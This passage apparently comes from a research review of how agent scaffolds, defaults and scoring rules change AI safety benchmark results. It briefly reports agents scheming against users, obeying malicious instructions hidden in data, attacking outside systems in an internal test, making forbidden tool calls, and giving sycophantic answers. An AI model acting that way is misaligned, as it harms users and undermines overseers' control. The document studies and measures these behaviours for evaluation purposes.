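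A splitting call could drop the email team's rule about outside addresses, just as a manager can when it passes on only part of the user's message. The rule would probably reach the workers if it were in the system message, because every worker prompt in Gringras's traces contained wording from the system message.

### Effects that cancel out

On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the average share of safe answers by only 0.4 points across all scored answers. The average says almost nothing about any particular model:

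| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

The scaffold's effect depends on the model. With direct calls, Opus resisted the user's opinion more than four times as often as Llama, but under map-reduce the two models resisted it almost equally often.

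Gringras looked for an explanation in the sub-questions. When they repeated the user's politics, values or opinions, the final answer was sycophantic in 74.6% of cases, compared with 60.3% when they did not. Opus repeated such details in about half of its runs and Llama in about a quarter, which fits the pattern. However, Gringras did this analysis after seeing the results, and it shows only a correlation.

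Across all four benchmarks, the map-reduce scaffold lowered Opus's score by 15.5 points and DeepSeek's by 15.1, while Llama's rose by 0.9. Opus's lead over Llama shrank from 18 points to 2. A company that chose Opus for its direct score and then ran it under map-reduce would get little of that advantage.

Individual answers can also change while the average barely changes. On Gringras's control set of factual questions about AI, map-reduce lowered the average by 0.8 points but changed the result on 30.9% of the items, with nearly as many changing from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

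### Shares of variance

Gringras also calculated how much of the variation in the results went with each factor. Each answer is either safe or unsafe, and the share of variance is the part of the differences between answers that a factor accounts for:

| Factor | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Model and benchmark in combination | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Scaffold and benchmark in combination | 1.5% |
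| Scaffold | 0.5% |
| Model and scaffold in combination | 0.5% |

Most of the rest, 77.6% of the total, is variation among answers that share the same model, scaffold and benchmark, including differences between individual questions.

It would be a mistake to read 0.5% as "scaffolds hardly matter". Shares of variance are small for almost anything that shifts a yes-or-no outcome by a few points. The four averages reported above are enough to show this:

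```
variance between the four averages  ≈ 0.0009
variance of a single answer         = 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.19
share                               ≈ 0.0009 / 0.19 ≈ 0.5%
```

The 0.5% and the 7.3-point drop are therefore two descriptions of the same result, and the drop is more useful to someone deciding whether to use map-reduce.

The 15.1% for benchmarks partly reflects how hard each test is and what it counts as safe. With direct calls, models gave safe answers to 90.8% of BBQ questions and 33.8% of sycophancy questions, but this difference doesn't mean that changing the benchmark makes a model less safe. The combination of model and benchmark matters more for comparing models, because it can change which model ranks higher.

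The model accounted for about three times as much variance as the scaffold. The model also mattered more in a study of coding agents, though that study measured ability rather than safety. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed public results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Most models had run in only one scaffold, which makes their effects hard to separate, so the most useful estimate comes from 35 runs in which 10 models and 10 scaffolds overlapped. The model accounted for 81% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 14% and the particular pairing for 5%. With so few runs, the scaffold's share could be anywhere from 2% to 39%.

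These percentages look far larger than Gringras's because Bulut leaves out the differences between questions and the chance variation in single answers. Limiting Gringras's figures in the same way to model, scaffold and their combination gives shares of roughly 60%, 20% and 20%. The methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but in both studies the model matters more than the scaffold, and the scaffold's share isn't negligible.

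A scaffold can also affect rankings without having a large average effect. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 benchmarks of what agents can do and estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well their rankings would hold up under new conditions. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for rankings of complete systems, each a model in a fixed scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for rankings of the models themselves. Adding any number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most about 0.1, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from testing in too few scaffolds. The study did not cover safety, but a researcher who wants to know which model is safer, rather than which product, may face the same problem.

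Gringras estimated a similar coefficient for an overall safety score based on the four benchmarks and got 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88. The calculation included only five models, and the interval is so wide that such a score could be nearly useless or quite reliable.

In small tests, chance can look like an effect of the scaffold. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a test of three models on 15 tasks. Changing only the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by up to 4 tasks. But rerunning Claude Sonnet 4.6 with nothing changed moved its score by 2 tasks, so part of a 4-task difference could easily be noise.

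### How the scoring rule changes the findings

An earlier version of Gringras's paper used a program to detect refusals from typical wording. The pre-registered plan called for a language model as judge, and the current version uses one. The change affected four of five exploratory findings:

| Finding | Scored by wording | Scored by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Map-reduce reduces needless refusals | −15.3 points | −13.7 points |
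| Three-way agreement collapses | −28.6 points | 0.0 points |
| DeepSeek's boundaries soften | −14.2 points | +3.6 points |
| Sub-calls leak information | 39.3% | 4.4% |
| Models have distinct safety patterns | Three distinct types | Distinct only on clear-cut requests |

Only the finding about needless refusals stayed much the same. The wording rule tended to classify a long, explanatory refusal as partial compliance. Agents often write more than a model that answers directly, so such a rule can penalize a scaffold for making replies longer.

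Another scoring error inflated CrewAI's lead over OpenAI's Agents SDK on the factual questions to 48 points. When a reply contained no clear answer letter, the program looked for any capital letter standing alone, and it sometimes counted the "I" in "I can determine that" as an answer. The Agents SDK setup produced long replies, which were more prone to this error than the one-letter replies from CrewAI's setup. After Gringras corrected the rule, the lead was 15 points. The error affected only the pilot with real frameworks.

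The main study also had an unintended setting. Gringras had planned to cap direct replies at 1,024 tokens and scaffolded replies at twice that, but a configuration error applied the 1,024-token cap to every condition. Of the 625 empty replies that Gringras excluded, 519 had reached the cap. The scoring of unreadable answers also affected the results. On the multiple-choice questions, ReAct lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by 1.6 points if such answers count as unsafe and raised it by 0.6 points if they are excluded.

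### Short questions and a pipeline built with one of the models

Gringras varied the scaffold's design but didn't separately test step limits, retries, error messages, truncation or summarization, so the study's 0.5% is not an estimate of the effect of defaults. Each scaffold also came with its own prompts, and the main comparison can't separate the prompts' effect from the design's.

The questions were short, and the agents had no tools that could affect anything outside the program. A model can choose the unbiased option in BBQ and still email the supplier without permission. The near-zero average for ReAct therefore doesn't conflict with the much larger effects in other experiments, such as the violations Chen measured after compaction or the gap in rejected attacks between AutoGen and CrewAI. In those experiments, the agents faced a forbidden request or an attacker.

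Gringras discloses that Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models, helped build the test pipeline. Prompts and scoring rules developed with Opus might suit its style of answering. Without Opus's results, the map-reduce loss falls from 7.3 to 5.6 points and remains clear, while the small effects of ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold are no longer statistically significant. Opus also lost more under map-reduce than any other model, which is some evidence against a general bias in its favour. Gringras still recommends replicating the study with a pipeline built by a different model. Gringras tested the models as they stood in February 2026, and newer ones may react differently.

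### Do agent safety benchmarks agree with one another?

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 benchmarks that test what agents do, whereas Gringras's benchmarks test answers. Of the 40, 24 measure only safety, so an agent that refuses everything or is too weak to do harm can score well on them. The search, which ended in March 2026, found no benchmark for the loss of safety instructions during compaction, the problem Chen's experiments address.

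A result in the catalogue also suggests that small changes to a scaffold can matter a great deal for agents. In one benchmark of scheming (an agent secretly working against its users' wishes), removing a single tool cut the scheming rate from 59% to 3%.

To see whether the benchmarks agree, Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four of them:

- AgentHarm measures whether an agent carries out harmful requests.
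- AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure whether it follows malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads.
- ODCV-Bench measures whether it breaks rules under pressure to reach a target.

They compared the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and averages 0.25 for four random ones. W was 0.10 (p = 0.94), and they conclude that the choice of benchmark can change which model is judged safer.

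There are reasons to doubt that figure. InjecAgent contributes almost nothing to it, because 10 of the 11 models with complete results scored zero. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 100% of the time against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, although none of these models followed any hidden instructions in InjecAgent. Li and colleagues attribute the high attack rates to very capable agents following all instructions, including malicious ones, and point out that the ranking is similar across most of AgentDojo's settings. But they calculated the attack rate as one minus a "security" score. If that score already counted successful attacks, the reported rates are inverted, and the ranking would be just as similar across settings.

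The conclusion depends on the direction of this column. W, calculated from the published, rounded scores with a correction for ties, is 0.19 as the column stands and 0.56 if it is reversed (p ≈ 0.01). Much of the agreement in the reversed case comes from Grok 4.20, which would then be the least safe of the 11 models on every benchmark. The raw AgentDojo logs would show which direction is right.

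## What must a study report for others to check its result?

Other researchers need to know the agents' settings to repeat a safety test. If they only want to check the score, they need the records of the runs and the rule used to score them. Several audits from 2026 found that much of this information was missing.

The largest audit, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), covers about 102,000 results. For tests of agents, Reuel and colleagues looked for an evaluation plan and the limits on each run, and found neither in any record. But their data on test runs came from *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared database, so a step limit reported only in a paper's appendix may have counted as missing.

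*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) examined the papers and their public code. None of the eight agent papers got a full score for describing its scaffold, because that required an exact identifier for the software environment, which no paper gave. The papers may still have reported their step limits. AgentBench, one of the eight, gives limits of 8 to 35 turns. *Reproducible, Explainable, and Effective Evaluations of Agentic AI for Software Engineering* (Li and Storhaug, 2026) examined 18 papers and found that all of them named their models, but only three gave exact versions.

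*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examines 50 popular code repositories for training and testing agents. None reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs next to the score. Most dropped such runs without any visible count.

None of these audits checked for all five settings examined here (step limits, retries, tool errors, truncation and summarization), so it is unknown how often safety studies report them. An audit of those studies would have to separate settings that a paper omits from settings that nobody can recover. For example, *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) ran its 356 tasks in OpenHands, a public scaffold. Anyone who knows the version can find the settings in the code if the researchers kept the defaults.

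### What reporting standards ask for

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) lists 13 reporting items, including open data, open evaluation code and tests of statistical significance. None of the items, as summarized in the paper, concerns retries, tool errors or compaction. The minimum fields in *Evaluation Cards* and the scheme used by Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi cover limits on a run but not the other settings.

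*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "Harness Card" ("harness" means scaffold) that covers all five. The paper's own completed card lists a limit of 50 steps, three attempts with increasing pauses, structured error messages and summaries of old steps. It doesn't name the model that wrote the summaries or give its prompt, although Chen's experiments suggest that the summarizer can matter more than the agent. The card has no field for how the researchers scored runs that reached the step limit.

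Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, also propose recording changes during a run, because some agents now edit their own tools and configuration. They cite a safety result from OpenAI, whose models had attacked outside systems during an internal test in July 2026. In a later evaluation, the models' tendency to do this fell under a production scaffold and system prompt, with the largest drop more than 100-fold. The result is preliminary, and the effects of the scaffold and prompt cannot be separated because both changed together, but a safety score would be hard to interpret without a description of either. Gertler and colleagues say no AI law yet requires a standard record of the scaffold.

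### A minimum report

The third column describes an invented test of the email team with 100 runs:

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Package, exact version and type of agent | `langgraph` 1.2.24, with the writer and the sender as nodes in the researchers' own graph |
| Models | Exact version for each role, and the dates of the runs | GPT-6.1 Sol for both agents, GPT-5.4-mini for summaries, December 1–3, 2026 |
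| End of a run | Termination condition, limit and what the limit counts | The sender replies without calling a tool, or the run reaches 25 super-steps |
| Retries | Number at each level | Model client 2, graph nodes 0, directory tool 2, email tool 0 |
| Tool errors | The text that the model receives | "Error: the directory did not respond" |
| Compaction | Trigger, method, prompt and what stays | Above 60,000 tokens, a summary replaces all but the newest 20 messages; the prompt is in the published files |
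| Standing constraint | Wording and position | "Ask me before sending anything outside the company", in the first user message |
| Outcomes | A count for each way a run ended, and how the researchers checked for harm | 10 runs finished with a violation, 60 finished without one, and 30 reached the limit without one; a program read the outbox after every run |

A study should report every limit on its runs. In *SA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that reproduce research papers, an outer program stopped each run after 2,700 seconds, regardless of the scaffold's step limit. A reader who knew only the step limit could misjudge when the runs ended.

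Prompts need their exact wording. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites differences of up to 76 points from changes in prompt formatting alone.

Most of these items take little space to report. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) states in one sentence that its agents took at most eight steps and kept only the two most recent observations.

### Scoring runs that stop early

In the example, 10 runs did harm, 60 finished safely and 30 reached the limit. The harm rate is 10% (10 out of 100) if the researchers count those 30 runs as safe, and 14.3% (10 out of 70) if they exclude them.

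Both figures are correct here because the program found no forbidden email in the 30 outboxes. Agents did harm in 10% of all runs under this limit and in 14.3% of completed runs. The second figure may better predict the harm rate under a higher limit, although agents that get stuck may behave differently from agents that finish. Without the outbox check, the harm rate across all runs could be anywhere from 10% to 40%.

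Published benchmarks differ in how they handle a run that reaches its limit. *SpatialBench* (2025) and *Accelerate Bench* (2026) count it as a failure. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) stops each run after five hours and grades the files the agent has produced. *EverydayBench* (2026) discards a run that times out and repeats the task until a run finishes.

These benchmarks measure ability, and their rules can produce misleading results in a safety test. The *EverydayBench* rule would exclude a run in which the sender emailed the supplier and then ran out of time. This could plausibly happen, because an agent may do much of its work before the time limit. In *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), the agent had already done enough to pass in 11.8% of the runs that timed out.

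How a study scores unfinished runs can also affect comparisons between scaffolds. In *Agents' Last Exam*, 5.7% of runs in OpenClaw reached the time limit, compared with 0.3% in OpenHands. Masters and colleagues compared two coding agents that used the same model on 500 tasks. One agent submitted no answer on 50 tasks, and the other submitted none on 4. The gap between their scores was 15.6 points when missing answers counted as failures and 13.3 points when they were excluded.

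A termination condition caused a larger error on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of agents. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examined a customer-service test in which the grader runs only after a formal ending, such as a stop signal from the simulated customer. A general-purpose agent often sent a closing message and quit without triggering a formal ending, so the grader checked only 51% of its runs. The leaderboard recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded the missing runs, the agent's score on tasks that used the airline's database rose from 0.30 to 0.43, closing a 13-point gap with a specialized agent.

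A safety test with the same fault might record every unchecked run as free of violations, which would make the agent look safer than it is. Liu recommends reporting the share of runs that the grader checked.

A study can reasonably repeat or exclude runs that fail because of the test equipment if it reports how many. *SpecPath* (2026) excludes such runs and reports their number, but counts an agent's own timeout as a failure. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) reports the number of repeated and excluded runs for each configuration, and its rankings stayed the same under two alternative rules.

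### An experiment on defaults

The experiments on retries, tool errors and compaction each varied one kind of setting. They used different tasks, and most ran in scaffolds built for the experiment. None compared all five settings on the same task.

Zhang and colleagues came closer to a joint test, but they changed the settings in groups. They ran three models on 100 software bugs in three scaffolds, all with the same step limit. The simplest scaffold had no retries, passed on raw tool errors and kept the full history. The second added retries, structured errors and summaries, and had fewer tools with shorter descriptions. Its fix rate was 3.5 to 7.0 percentage points higher than the simplest scaffold's, depending on the model, but the experiment can't show which change helped.

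Zhang and colleagues also report that the scaffold caused 7.8 times as much variance as the model. They had chosen three models with nearly equal coding scores, so switching between them caused little variance. Their result therefore doesn't contradict Bulut's finding that the model matters more.

An experiment on defaults would keep the model, prompts, tools and email threads the same and change one setting at a time:

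| Group | Difference from the baseline |
|---|---|
| Baseline | None (25 steps, no retries, errors passed on as text, full history) |
| Step limit | 100 steps |
| Retries | Two retries of each failed tool call |
| Tool errors | An exception ends the run |
| Truncation | The model receives only the newest 20 messages |
| Summarization | A summary replaces all but the newest 20 messages |

The number of runs depends on the size of the effect that the researchers want to detect. Suppose a default raises the harm rate from 10% to 20%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. With *p*₁ and *p*₂ as the two harm rates, the number of runs in each group is approximately:

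```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²
  = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01
  ≈ 200
```

The six groups would need about 1,200 runs in total, but with five comparisons against the baseline, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 25%. Testing each comparison at the 1% level keeps that chance below 5% and requires about 290 runs per group.

Detecting a smaller effect takes far more runs, about 680 per group for a rise from 10% to 15%. The overall effect also shrinks if the default is rarely triggered. If summarization happens in only a quarter of the runs, a 10-point effect becomes 2.5 points overall, and the experiment needs about 2,500 runs per group. The threads should therefore be long enough to trigger compaction and reach the step limit, the directory should sometimes fail, and every thread should include an outsider. The resulting harm rates would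 apply to these difficult conditions, not to everyday use.

The formula assumes independent runs. Twenty repetitions of 10 threads give less information than 200 different threads, because runs on the same thread tend to end the same way. The best plan is to run each of 200 threads once in every group. A study still needs many runs at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model choose its most likely output. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that scores varied between 10 identical evaluations at that setting.

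The researchers could then test pairs of defaults, since one may strengthen another's effect. For instance, a higher step limit gives the scaffold more occasions to summarize. Suppose the higher limit and summarization each raise the harm rate from 10% to 20%. If their effects add up, the rate with both is 30%. If the rate is actually 40%, detecting the difference requires about 510 runs per group.

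Nine pairs are possible, because truncation and summarization are alternatives. With the baseline and the five single changes, that makes 15 groups and 7,650 runs. Testing all 24 combinations of the settings, with 128 runs of each, takes only about 3,100 runs, because each run contributes to several comparisons. But each result is then an average over the other settings, not the effect of changing a single default.

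### Cost, new versions and changed settings

The first objection is cost. Zhang and colleagues report model costs of about $216 for their experiment, or at most 24 cents per run. At that price, 1,200 runs would cost less than $300 and 3,100 runs less than $750. Runs with long email histories would cost more.

Recording the settings takes little code. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote additions of about 30 lines for two open-source agent programs to save the settings at the end of each run. Full logs take more space, and Li and Storhaug suggest publishing summaries instead. A summary is a poor substitute for the full log when checking a standing constraint, because it may omit the relevant message.

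Researchers can also use full logs to make safety findings without new runs. Masters and colleagues reanalysed public data from a test that scored whether agents' written responses refused harmful requests. Of 4,855 responses judged safe, 1,002 came with a forbidden tool call.

Another objection is that frameworks change so often that results are soon out of date. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents*, found that 45.3% of about 57,780 development records from 30 agent projects concerned the scaffold. If researchers pin the exact release of every package and publish the configuration files, others can check the old result, but only a new test can show whether it holds for a later release. It also helps to report each setting's value, such as "a summary above 60,000 tokens", because the meaning of "default summarization" changes when the default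 does. The evaluation code needs a fixed version too. Liu found that when a newer grader misread four saved files, their scores fell by 59 to 82 points without an error message.

Developers may also override the defaults, and none of the audits shows how many do. If most do, testing only the defaults provides little information about the agents people use. The experiment above would still help those developers because it measures the effect of changing a setting. They could compare their configuration with the published one to see which results apply.

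Only a log of each request can show what the model received, because a configuration file shows what should have happened. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes a scaffold that would record which constraints each compaction kept or dropped and link to the full history. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of existing agent logs, which rarely contained users' approvals and never contained timestamps. If the email team's log had the same gaps, nobody could tell whether the user had approved a message before the sender sent it.

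The log also has to show whether the agent or the grader took each action. In 68% of the 2,334 customer-service records that Liu examined, the list of the agent's actions included actions by the grader. In 58 of them, the agent had not called any tool, but the record showed the complete correct sequence of tool calls. A researcher who counted forbidden actions in a log like this could blame the agent for something the grader did.
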